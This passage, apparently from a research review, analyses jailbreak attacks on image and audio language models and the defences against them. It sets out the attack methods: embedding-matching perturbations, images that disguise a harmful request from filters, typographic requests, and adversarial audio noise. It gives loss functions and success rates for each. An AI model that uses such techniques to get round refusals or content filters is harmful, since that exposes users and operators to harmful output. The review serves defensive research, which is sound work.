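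The effect was smaller on three commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The average success rate was 32%, up from 20% without an attack, and the new wording may account for part of the increase.

In *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues report higher transfer rates on recent models. Images they optimised on Qwen3-VL succeeded on 70.0% of requests to InternVL3.5 and 78.6% of requests to Gemma 3. Plain text requests succeeded about 5% of the time on each. On commercial models, the images succeeded 41.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 47.1% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

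The attack behind these figures guides its search with small classifiers trained on the target model's responses to jailbreak images, so the attacker must have queried the target or have data from someone who did. The figures therefore don't measure transfer to an unknown model. Zhang and colleagues also tested FORCE, an attack designed to rely less on features specific to the model used for optimisation. FORCE reached 66.1% on InternVL3.5 and 74.6% on Gemma 3. If it used no information about those two models, its results are better evidence that images can transfer.

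Transfer could become easier as models grow. Gupta and colleagues cite work arguing that the internal representations of large models are converging, which would help representation-space attacks transfer. In Cui and colleagues' tests, attack images made using a 7-billion-parameter model generally transferred better than those made using a 2-billion-parameter one, but larger target models were harder to break. It is too early to say which effect will matter more.

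### Transfer and defence

The failure of unrestricted images to transfer between models gives some support to the idea that images act like internal perturbations in adapter-based models. It is much weaker evidence that a defence against one kind of attack will stop the other, because transfer depends on how two models differ, while a defence depends on how one model responds to whatever vectors the attacker can produce.

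GCG suffixes often transfer between models and soft prompts rarely do, but training on embedding perturbations with CAT still made models much more resistant to GCG. Two attacks can therefore share a defence even if they transfer differently, though similar transfer behaviour doesn't guarantee a shared defence. Circuit breakers stopped most PGD images but failed against unlimited embedding attacks, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.

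Poor transfer does not protect a defended model against an attacker who has its weights and can optimise a new image for it. Without the weights, an attacker may have to rely on images that transfer, and the images that transferred best in Cui and colleagues' experiments contained patterns that several models seem to recognise. Neither CAT nor SafeMLLM steers its training perturbations towards such patterns. A developer would therefore need to test a defended model both on images optimised against it and on images optimised to transfer from other models.

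## Images that mislead the encoder or carry the request themselves

CAT, LAT and SafeMLLM train a language model to refuse typed harmful requests while its vectors are perturbed. An attacker can instead alter a few pixels of the router photograph to give it the embeddings of a different, normal photograph, or write or draw the request in a picture, which requires no altered pixels. In both cases the language model receives ordinary image embeddings, so training it to resist unusual ones may not help.

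### Giving one photograph the embeddings of another

Suppose an employee asks an assistant whether the router in a photograph has its warning light on. Someone who wants to hide the warning could alter the photograph *x* so that the encoder's output matches its output for *x*′, a photograph of the same router with the light off. If f is the encoder, the attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖f(*x* + δ) − f(*x*′)‖₂ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

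This takes the encoder's gradients but not the language model's, and many multimodal models use a public encoder such as CLIP.

If the match is exact, the projector's output matches too, and the language model has no information to distinguish the altered photograph from a genuine *x*′. Training the language model further can't fix this, because if it learned to answer that the light is on for these embeddings, it would be wrong whenever someone sent the genuine *x*′.

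Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, used embedding matching to get past refusals. They split a harmful request into a vague typed sentence, such as a request to explain how to make the things shown, and an image that supplied the subject. The image looked harmless, but its CLIP embedding was very close to that of a harmful target. Making one took 10 to 15 minutes on a single modest GPU. The researchers tried four kinds of target for each of eight kinds of harmful content, and three people who had not seen the inputs judged the answers. These are the average success rates:

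| Target of the match | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, through CLIP's text network | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of the harmful subject | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture containing both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Optimising images to match text embeddings almost never worked. Shayegani and colleagues suspect the modality gap is the reason, because the resulting image embeddings are probably far from those of real images. The attacks that succeeded had ordinary image embeddings, whereas embedding-level defences are designed for unusual ones. The researchers attribute the lower success rates on LLaMA-Adapter V2 to its weaker understanding of images and warn against reading them as a sign of safety.

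They also argue that LLaVA cannot distinguish the altered image from its target. This is strictly true only if every vector LLaVA receives matches. A text target can only be compared with the single summary vector CLIP computes for a whole image, but LLaVA receives one vector per patch. If the researchers also used the summary vector to match picture targets, the patch vectors may have matched less closely, but the success rates suggest that LLaVA still received enough of the target's content.

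An attacker can use the same method against an innocent user. In one test, the user asked for a cover letter, a shopping message or an email to a boss, with an altered image in the conversation. LLaVA included the hidden content in its answer 75% to 81% of the time, depending on the target. Refusal training is of little help here because the user didn't ask for anything harmful.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered images and sounds so that their embeddings matched those of targets of another kind, such as a sentence the attacker chose. They minimised 1 − cos(f(*x* + δ), f(*y*)), where f is the encoder, δ is the perturbation and *y* is the target. Against two open encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, this made classifiers give the attacker's label more than 99% of the time at standard perturbation budgets. The altered inputs were closer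 to their targets than related inputs are to each other, so a close match is no evidence that an image is authentic. The researchers also fooled Amazon's commercial Titan encoder on 42% of images without access to its weights.

Text targets worked in these experiments, although they had failed on LLaVA. This is probably because the systems attacked here use the shared summary vector directly, whereas LLaVA passes CLIP's patch features through a projector trained only on real images.

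Later work confirmed that this kind of attack can carry over between models with the same encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered photographs by up to 4/255 to spoil the captions written by OpenFlamingo, which uses CLIP but has a different language model from LLaVA. The same photographs cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. For jailbreak images, sharing an encoder had not been enough for an attack to transfer between models. Spoiling a caption is easier because almost any large error in the encoder's output is enough, whereas a jailbreak has to push a particular language model towards a particular answer.

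### Requests written or drawn in the image

Typographic attacks such as FigStep print the harmful question in the picture and need no optimisation. The encoder works as intended and produces the output it would for any ordinary picture of text. A typographic benchmark therefore measures whether a model still refuses when the request arrives in an image, not whether it resists adversarial noise. As Cui and colleagues point out, FigStep also needs a different image for every request, so a FigStep score is an average over many images and doesn't show how effective any single image is.

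An attack of this kind succeeds only if the model reads the request and then complies. A low success rate can mean that the model refuses well or that it reads badly, and a benchmark that counts only harmful answers doesn't separate the two. The choice of requests also affects the success rate. Cui and colleagues used FigStep's images but left out the questions about law, finance and health, because whether an answer to them is harmful may depend on the model, and including them could make the success rates misleadingly high.

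Refusals have differed between typed text and text in images since the first commercial models that accepted images. In 2023, Shayegani and colleagues found that Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing treated text in images as instructions, although Bing often ended the conversation when someone typed the same instruction.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) compares image and text versions of several attacks on more recent models, and counts misunderstandings separately. These are the results when the request took the form of a riddle:

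| Model and version | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, image | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B), text | 27.1% | 38.1% | 1.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B), image | 12.4% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 16.7% |

Both models refused the image riddles less often than the text ones, but also complied less often, because they misunderstood about twice as many. Among the riddles they understood, Qwen3-VL complied with about 55% in either version, while Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 17% of the image riddles and 35% of the text ones. With ciphers, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with more of the image versions than the text ones, and it refused fewer than half of the image versions but nearly all the text ones. Putting a request in an image can therefore weaken refusals,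 but it doesn't do so for every attack.

FigStep is only the simplest form of typographic attack. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) tried it on a sample of 50 requests to Qwen3.5-27B, then built their dataset of 47,524 attacks from other methods. About 45% of the dataset comes from two methods that also rely on text or diagrams in the image, one of which lays out the request as a flowchart. The researchers used the dataset to test commercial models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They note that recent models often give partly harmful or evasive answers, which makes it harder to score whether an attack succeeded. A model that refuses every FigStep image might still answer a request in a flowchart, so a developer who reports only FigStep results has tested very little of this kind of attack.

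### Training the encoder to ignore small changes

The remedy for a misled encoder is to make its output less sensitive to small pixel changes. Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a method called FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder φ to minimise

max over *z* of ‖φ(*z*) − φ₀(*x*)‖₂², subject to ‖*z* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here *x* is a clean image, *z* is an altered version of it and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder. PGD searches for the *z* that moves the new encoder's output furthest from φ₀(*x*), and training then moves that output back toward φ₀(*x*). This target also keeps the new encoder close to the original on clean images, so a developer can put it into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model. FARE needs no labels, and its two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

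TeCoA, an earlier method, trained the encoder to assign altered photographs to the right ImageNet category. This training ties the encoder's features to a fixed list of category names and can change the features' length in ways the projector was never trained to handle. LLaVA performed worse on clean images with TeCoA than with FARE.

The table gives the performance of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on clean images and on images attacked with a budget of 4/255. The attacker had access to the new encoder's weights.

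| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | General questions (VQAv2) | Questions about text in images (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 74.5% → 0.0% | 37.1% → 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 → 31.0 | 71.7% → 23.0% | 31.9% → 9.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 → 40.9 | 68.3% → 30.5% | 27.6% → 10.9% |

FARE resists the attack much better than an undefended encoder, but the attack still makes LLaVA answer most questions wrong. FARE also lowers accuracy on clean images, modestly for general questions and much more for reading text. With the stronger version of FARE, LLaVA lost about a quarter of its accuracy on text in images. Its score on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't there also fell, from 84.5 to 76.3.

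Encoders trained this way are much better at stopping an attacker who wants one exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen strings, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 photographs for each string and 10,000 optimisation steps. Every attempt succeeded against the original encoder, even at 2/255, but none succeeded against the stronger FARE encoder, even at 4/255. The attack was much less successful with only 500 steps, so the number of steps matters in such tests.

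Two 2026 methods also replace the encoder and improve slightly on FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* adds a second loss that keeps an altered image close to its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. With perturbations of 2/255, its average accuracy on four question sets was 30.1%, compared with 29.0% for FARE. On clean images, its accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 48.1% for FARE and 55.3% for the original encoder.

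In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder with a TeCoA loss and another with a FARE loss, and also trained each to imitate the other on clean images. The final encoder uses a running average of their weights. Under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, LLaVA answered 23.0% of questions correctly with this encoder and 20.7% with FARE, but on clean images it answered 45.0% correctly, compared with 48.0% with FARE.

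Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that keeping an encoder close to CLIP limits how robust it can become. They used encoders trained from the start on adversarial images, then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points and accuracy on questions by 11.7% over the replacement encoders. Encoders trained on adversarial pairs of images and text were much more suitable than encoders trained only to classify ImageNet. However, the developer has to train the multimodal model again, and avoiding that is FARE's main convenience.

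Malik and colleagues also tried applying strong random transformations to each image before an ordinary model receives it, a defence that takes much less computation. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, but the attacker did not know about the transformations. In the *Adversarial Illusions* experiments, attacks designed to withstand JPEG compression got past that defence 88% and 94% of the time, so the random transformations also need to be tested against an attacker who knows about them.

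### What each defence leaves open

A robust encoder does nothing about a language model that is willing to help. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the Visual Adversarial Attack on LLaVA with and without FARE, using its 40 harmful instructions. The table gives the number that the model answered:

| Perturbation budget | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
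| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

At a perturbation size of 32/255, the attack made LLaVA answer 16 more instructions with the original encoder but only three more with FARE, even though FARE was trained on perturbations an eighth that size. LLaVA still answered about a third of the instructions without an attack, and lowering that share would require changing the language model or adding a separate filter. The researchers call the test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness.

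The break-in example can be used to compare the two defences:

| What the attacker sends | Robust encoder | Language model trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The typed request with optimised noise | Limits how far the noise moves the embeddings | Can refuse despite the movement |
| A photograph altered to match another harmless one | Keeps the embeddings closer to the true ones | Has nothing to refuse |
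| The request printed in an image | Has no effect unless it makes the words hard to read | Can refuse if its refusals extend to requests in images |
| The typed request alone | Has no effect | Can refuse |

The images in *Jailbreak in Pieces* belong partly to the second row and partly to the third, because they are altered to match the embedding of a harmful image. A robust encoder would prevent this disguise from working, but the attacker could then upload the harmful image itself. The disguise helps only when a person or an automatic filter checks images before the model receives them.

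Malik and colleagues come closest to measuring how the two sides work together. They trained LLaVA's projector and language model on adversarial images, with the correct caption or answer as the target. This training made the model worse on both clean and attacked images when the encoder was an ordinary CLIP, but added 1.9 points on captioning and 4.3% on question answering when the encoder was robust.

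The failure with ordinary CLIP makes sense if the attack gives one image the embeddings of another. Training would then pair the embeddings of a router whose light is off with the answer that the light is on, which would confuse the model. Refusal training avoids this because the right response to a typed break-in request is the same whatever the picture shows. That may be why CAT and SafeMLLM worked with CLIP encoders that had not been made robust, while training for accuracy did not.

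Malik and colleagues' robust models also produced much less toxic text under jailbreak attacks, without training on jailbreaks. Their study didn't combine a robust encoder with refusal training. The defence by Lu, Pang and colleagues, which trains both the projector and the language model, comes closer, but its tests included hardly any adversarial noise. A proper comparison would test LLaVA with FARE alone, with SafeMLLM alone and with both, on images optimised against each version.

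### Refusing a request once the model has understood it

Defenders of language-model training can argue that it could also work against requests printed in images. To answer a question in an image, a model has to work out what the question is, and by then its hidden states should resemble those for the same question typed out. Training that targets harmful outputs, as circuit breakers do, or harmful concepts, as SEA does, could then work however the request arrived. This argument requires only that the later states converge, not that the image embeddings resemble words at the input.

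Some evidence supports it. In *LatentLens*, the text closest to an image vector usually described the picture. FigStep succeeded less often after CAT and SafeMLLM, though not necessarily because the models recognised the requests. When Claude Haiku 4.5 understood the request in a riddle, it was no more likely to comply if the riddle was an image than if it was text.

The cipher results count against it, because the same model refused far fewer of the image versions and complied more often. The model must have decoded the requests it answered. A model may decide whether to refuse before it has finished decoding the picture, but the success rates can't confirm this.

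*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a defence that adjusts text and image representations separately. On Qwen2.5-VL, removing the text part raised the success rate of mainly textual jailbreaks from 6.55% to 14.3%, and removing the image part raised the success rate of one PGD image attack from 4.60% to 46.13%. The text part alone therefore did not block most of the harm that came through images. This is only indirect evidence about the reply, because the defence isn't refusal training and the PGD images contained noise rather than a readable request.

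A direct test would give a defended model the same harmful requests in typed and printed form, along with some harmless printed questions, and count misunderstandings separately. Even a model that did perfectly on this test would not protect the employee with the altered router photograph. The question is harmless and the picture appears to show a router with its light off, so the training has no harmful concept to act on.

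## Adversarial audio

If someone speaks the break-in request instead of typing it, the request enters the language model as a series of continuous vectors, which an attacker could change by adding faint noise to the recording. This noise alters the representation of the request itself, much as CAT's perturbations do in training, whereas an adversarial image leaves a typed request's embeddings unchanged. CAT may therefore suit speech better than images, although it starts from the embeddings of typed words.

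### From waveform to language model

Qwen2-Audio, an open 7-billion-parameter model, uses the encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition network. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, set out the path from the waveform to the encoder's output. Each stage on the way to the language model loses some detail:

1. The recording stores the waveform as samples. At 16,000 samples per second, it cannot hold frequencies above 8,000 hertz.
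2. Software measures the energy in short overlapping windows, sorts it into frequency bands and takes the logarithm, which gives a log-Mel spectrogram. This step discards phase (where each wave is in its cycle) and merges neighbouring frequencies.
3. The encoder turns the spectrogram into feature vectors. Whisper's developers trained it on speech, so it may keep little of other sounds. SALMONN, another audio model, adds a second encoder called BEATs to describe them.
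4. An adapter merges neighbouring vectors, which blurs their timing, and maps them to the length of the language model's embeddings.

Qwen2-Audio converts one second of sound from 16,000 samples into 12,800 spectrogram values, and then into 25 embeddings that contain 102,400 numbers in total. Changes to the sound can therefore reach at most 12.5% of the embedding dimensions, close to the 14% that images can reach in LLaVA-1.5.

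Some voice assistants transcribe the recording and send only the text to the language model, so noise can't affect the answer unless it changes the transcript. Models that process sound directly respond differently to spoken text than text-only models do to written text. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song et al., 2025) converted text jailbreaks to speech and found that they succeeded only 9.1% of the time on models that process sound directly, compared with 42.7% for text on text-only models.

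According to *The Alignment Curse* (2026), developers typically begin by training the audio encoder and projector to map sound into the same embedding space as text, while keeping the language model fixed. The first stage of LLaVA's training has the same purpose for images, though image embeddings still ended up far from word embeddings. A defender would have to measure how far speech embeddings are from word embeddings before relying on CAT's small budget.

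### Continuous embeddings and discrete tokens

Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN give the language model continuous embeddings. SpeechGPT instead converts each stretch of sound into one of a fixed set of audio tokens, which its developers added to the language model's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues report that continuous models are more common, partly because discrete tokens lose more information.

The rounding makes gradients harder to use, as it does with Chameleon's image tokens. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches for harmful sequences of audio tokens and then synthesises a recording from them. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports a white-box attack that consistently got past SpeechGPT's refusals across six categories of harmful questions.

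When a model converts audio into discrete tokens, a recording can only change which tokens the model receives. A perturbed embedding doesn't match any of those tokens, so swapping audio tokens during training would be closer to the real attack. Continuous perturbations might still help, since CAT, which trains on them, made models more resistant to GCG, an attack that also swaps tokens.

### Loudness, length and survival

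Researchers can limit audio noise by the largest change to any sample, as they do with pixels. They also describe its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂),

where *x* is the recording and δ is the noise. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, report a ratio above 50 dB for PGD attacks on speech models, even without a limit on the noise. At exactly 50 dB, the recording's L2 norm is 316 times that of the noise.

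Copying this ratio into embedding space would give a budget of 0.32% of an embedding's length, about a sixteenth of the smallest budget used in CAT. But the embeddings may move much further, partly because the spectrogram is logarithmic. Suppose the speech has an average level of 0.1, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, and falls to 0.001 during a pause. An attacker adds steady noise with a level of 0.000316, so the ratio is 50 dB while the person is speaking. If the noise has the same frequencies as the recording and lines up with its waves, it raises the level of the speech by 0.3%, or 0.027 dB, and the level of the pause by 32%, or 2.4 dB. The spectrogram therefore changes almost 90 times as much in the pause, and the encoder may amplify that change further.

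The ratio is also a poor guide to what people notice. A loud sound can mask a quieter one at a nearby frequency. Ziv and colleagues cite research in which simple distortion measures such as this one correlated poorly with listeners' judgments. Comparing the ratio with that of image noise doesn't help much either, because changing every value of a mid-grey image by 8/255 gives a ratio of about 24 dB and is hard to see, while steady noise under speech at the same ratio is usually audible.

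Limits on the change to each audio sample vary widely between studies. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) found the added noise inaudible at limits of 0.001 or less. Ziv and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.02, and *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 0.05. For speech with a level of 0.1, constant noise at 0.001, 0.02 and 0.05 would give signal-to-noise ratios of 40, 14 and 6 dB. Ziv and colleagues call their noise subtle and *SPIRIT* describes its noise as imperceptible, but listeners would probably hear noise close to the limit in either study.

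The scale of the recording matters too. In their strongest attack, Alexos and colleagues changed each sample by 0.001 per step, which in this example would lower the ratio to 40 dB after a single step. Their figure of 50 dB must therefore come from a weaker attack, louder speech or a different scale.

An attacker can also make a recording longer, whereas LLaVA-1.5 resizes every photograph to the same number of pixels. The extra seconds add embeddings without changing the spoken request. Chen and colleagues put their jailbreak sound after the user's speech, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will say or how long they will speak. Very short additions can have some effect. When Gupta and colleagues put an optimised snippet of 0.01 seconds before a piece of music, SALMONN gave harmful answers to 16.7% of prompts that it had previously declined. Random noise succeeded on 8%, though,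 so the optimised snippet may have added little beyond that.

Playing a recording through a loudspeaker adds echoes and other distortion. Gupta and colleagues played nine of their attacks aloud and recorded them with a phone, and the average success rate fell from 30.0% to 12.8%. Removing the highest and lowest frequencies made almost no difference. But an attacker can prepare for the distortion. Chen and colleagues simulated varied room echoes while optimising their noise. They report that their attacks succeeded over the air 88% of the time when the attacker controlled the whole prompt and 70% when the attacker could only add sound after the user's prompt.

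Lossy formats such as MP3 discard sound that people are unlikely to notice, which is where an attacker would try to hide noise. But ordinary processing can also weaken refusals. Feng and colleagues tried random combinations of changes such as compression, pitch shifts and echoes, and counted an attack as successful if any version worked. This raised the success rate across ten open models from 7.1% to 22.3%. Varying the language and the speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender and speed raised it to 45.8%. Those versions are ordinary speech with no optimised noise, so a defence trained on small perturbations of one version of a request may not cover them.

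### Misled encoders and broken refusals

Published success rates for audio attacks measure quite different things:

| Study | Model | Noise | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziv and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | One pattern for all recordings, up to 0.02 | The model transcribes the attacker's command exactly | 72.8% to 92.6% |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | One pattern per request, up to 0.05 | The answer contains a compliant phrase | 79.5% |
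| Djanibekov and colleagues | LLaMA-Omni | One pattern per request, up to 0.05 | The answer contains a compliant phrase | 91.7% |
| Gupta and colleagues | SALMONN (7B) | One pattern for many prompts, with various limits | A language model judges the answer toxic or harmful | Up to 65% |

The attack by Ziv and colleagues is the audio counterpart of giving one photograph the embeddings of another. They synthesised a spoken command, such as "Unlock the door", and optimised a single noise pattern so that any recording containing it would produce nearly the same encoder output as the command. If Aₜ and Bₜ are the encoder's vectors at position *t* for the noisy recording and the command, the loss is

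(1/L) · Σₜ (1 − cos(Aₜ, Bₜ)),

where L is the number of vectors. Leaving out the language model made the optimisation 3.7 times as fast as an attack on the whole model. The finished pattern worked on speakers and accents that it had never met in training, while random noise within the same limit never worked.

As with matched photographs, training the language model to refuse doesn't address this problem. The tests also don't show that the attack defeats refusals. If the target were a harmful command, a model that refuses it in normal speech might also refuse the disguised version.

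Djanibekov and colleagues synthesised speech for 246 harmful questions and ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on each recording to make the model agree to answer. Neither of the two models tested complied with any of the questions as text, as clean speech or as speech with random noise, so the successes come from the optimisation. But the scoring is generous, since it counts as a success a response in which Qwen2-Audio agreed to a request for a book promoting illegal drugs and then summarised *The Great Gatsby*.

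The noise may also have made some harmful words harder to recognise. When Whisper transcribed the attacked recordings, it got 6% to 17% of the words wrong, depending on the category, and in one case "bomb" became "van". Part of the attack's success could come from hiding the word that would trigger a refusal.

### Noise that a model hears as speech

To study what audio jailbreaks encode, Gupta and colleagues optimised recordings, without a typed prompt, to make SALMONN produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then played each recording alongside typed prompts that the model normally declined. They also logged Whisper's transcription and BEATs' sound labels as the attack progressed.

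With no limit on the noise, Whisper often transcribed the audio as hostile first-person speech, even though people could not understand it. The transcription of a song with the words "Perfect Love" became "I'm a bigot man!" after 100 rounds of training. The transcription of a child's question about the world's highest mountain became "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world." The BEATs labels also began to include speech. At some points, success rates jumped just as the transcription became especially unpleasant.

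These attacks probably work partly through meaning. The language model receives something like a hateful speaker's words and continues in the same manner, as it might after reading a hostile text prompt. The writing-like patterns in Cui and colleagues' images could work similarly. *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* offers some support, because adversarial audio with meaningful content succeeded slightly more often than random noise against a discrete model.

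The choice of target may have encouraged this result, since hateful sentences naturally follow hateful speech. An attack targeting "Sure, here is how" might produce different transcriptions.

When Gupta and colleagues limited the noise to keep it unobtrusive, the transcriptions and sound labels matched those of the original recordings. The attacks still succeeded on 7% to 40% of prompts, and one attack in their degradation tests, with inaudible noise at a limit of 0.001, started at 56.7%. An attack therefore doesn't need recognisable speech to succeed. However, SALMONN's language model receives the encoders' features rather than the transcript, so the noise could still carry some meaning that Whisper's transcription misses.

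A defender may need to prepare both for noise that leaves the transcription unchanged and for noise that the model interprets as hostile speech. Embedding perturbations are a more natural substitute for the first kind. The second kind requires the model to refuse despite a misleading context, so training on spoken jailbreaks with meaningful content may help more than embedding perturbations.

### Defences inside the model

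*SPIRIT* proposes a defence that repairs the model's activations while it answers. It assumes that adversarial noise acts mainly through neurons that are unusually sensitive to it, and works in three steps:

1. Run the attacked recording and a clean version through the model, and compare each neuron's activations.
2. Select the neurons with the largest average differences, in either the audio encoder or the language model.
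3. Run the attacked recording again, replacing those neurons' activations with the values from the clean version.

Djanibekov and colleagues call the third step activation patching. They compared it with adding 1 to the selected activations, with removing the noise from the recording before the model receives it, and with adding random noise, the defence proposed in *SpeechGuard* (2024). These are some of the results on Qwen2-Audio:

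| Defence | Attacks blocked | Usefulness score (out of 10) | Transcription errors on clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| Random noise, up to 5/255 | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.3% |
| Denoising the recording | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.9% |
| Patching 10% of language-model neurons | 98.5% | 6.83 | 3.5% |
| Adding 1 to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 100% | 5.97 | 85.9% |

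Patching the language model stopped almost every attack in one set-up and did not reduce usefulness in another. To measure safety, the researchers copied activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have. The model had refused every clean request, so copying enough of those activations should bring the refusal back. To measure usefulness, they copied activations from a denoised recording, as a deployed version would have to do.

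The study therefore doesn't show how many attacks patching would block in practice. Denoising alone blocked 99.2%, so patching's main benefit might be preserving the quality of answers. Patching also triples the computation needed for each answer. The researchers don't report re-optimising any attack with the defence in place, and an attacker who knew about the denoiser could look for noise that survives it. The safety scores also count nonsense as a blocked attack, so the defence in the last row could score 100% while making the model mishear most words.

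SPIRIT edits activations at inference and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not a form of LAT. Its results are still somewhat encouraging for LAT. Restoring 5% of the language model's neurons blocked 96.3% of attacks, and choosing the most affected neurons worked better than choosing at random. Much of the noise's effect must pass through a small share of the hidden activations, and LAT might be able to imitate that effect without audio.

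Alexos and colleagues used adversarial training, but perturbed the waveform itself. They built speech models from an audio encoder and FLAN-T5, an older family of language models. In each adversarial round, PGD altered spoken harmful requests to elicit agreement, and the model learned to refuse the altered recordings. Rounds of ordinary training on harmless questions alternated with these. The training used four hours of harmful speech and 150 hours of harmless speech. An automated judge gave the 3-billion-parameter version these rates of safe answers:

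| Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions only | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| With refusals of clean speech | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| With refusals of attacked speech | 100% | 71.2% |

Without an attack, ordinary refusal training was enough to make nearly all answers safe, and training on attacked speech mattered mainly under attack. The test had only 66 requests, and the true safety rates are probably lower because the judge caught only 65% of the answers that people had marked as unsafe. The result also depended heavily on the amount of harmless data. With 25 hours instead of 150, adversarial training left only 18.2% of answers safe under the same attack, worse than ordinary refusal training.

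SEA may be closer to an embedding-level defence for audio. Lu and colleagues report good results for speech as well as images and video, using only text to prepare the training data. But as with images, these results alone are not evidence that it protects against optimised noise.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no direct test of CAT, LAT or circuit breakers against adversarial audio, on speech models or on models that accept both sound and images. Feng and colleagues' survey lists three training-based defences for audio models: Alexos and colleagues' waveform training, SEA, and a method that reshapes internal representations to balance safety against needless refusals. Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM on images and caution that it may not work against audio. Alexos and colleagues state that text-based defences do not extend to adversarial audio, but they do not report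 testing any.

The experiment that Yin and colleagues ran for images could be adapted to Qwen2-Audio:

1. Take out the language model and make several copies. Train one with CAT, one with targeted LAT and one with circuit breakers, using only text. Train another on the same refusals without any perturbation.
2. Reconnect each copy to the original audio encoder and adapter, and check that it can still transcribe speech and answer harmless spoken questions.
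3. Optimise new noise against every copy, with limits ranging from 0.001 to 0.05 and several restarts. Test harmful requests in speech as well as typed requests accompanied by a noisy recording.
4. Judge the complete answers, and record how far the noise moved the embeddings and whether it changed the transcription.

The copy trained without perturbations is essential, because ordinary refusal training accounted for much of the improvement in the speech models that Alexos and colleagues tested. If the CAT copy did much better than that one, the resistance would have transferred from text to audio. Another copy trained on attacked waveforms would show how much protection a defender loses by training on text alone.

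The transcriptions would help explain any failures. A defended model might resist noise that leaves the words unchanged but fail on noise that it transcribes as hostile speech. If the model accepts both sound and images, researchers could also test the same defended copy on an optimised photograph and an optimised recording, each with the same typed request. This would show whether protection against one extends to the other.
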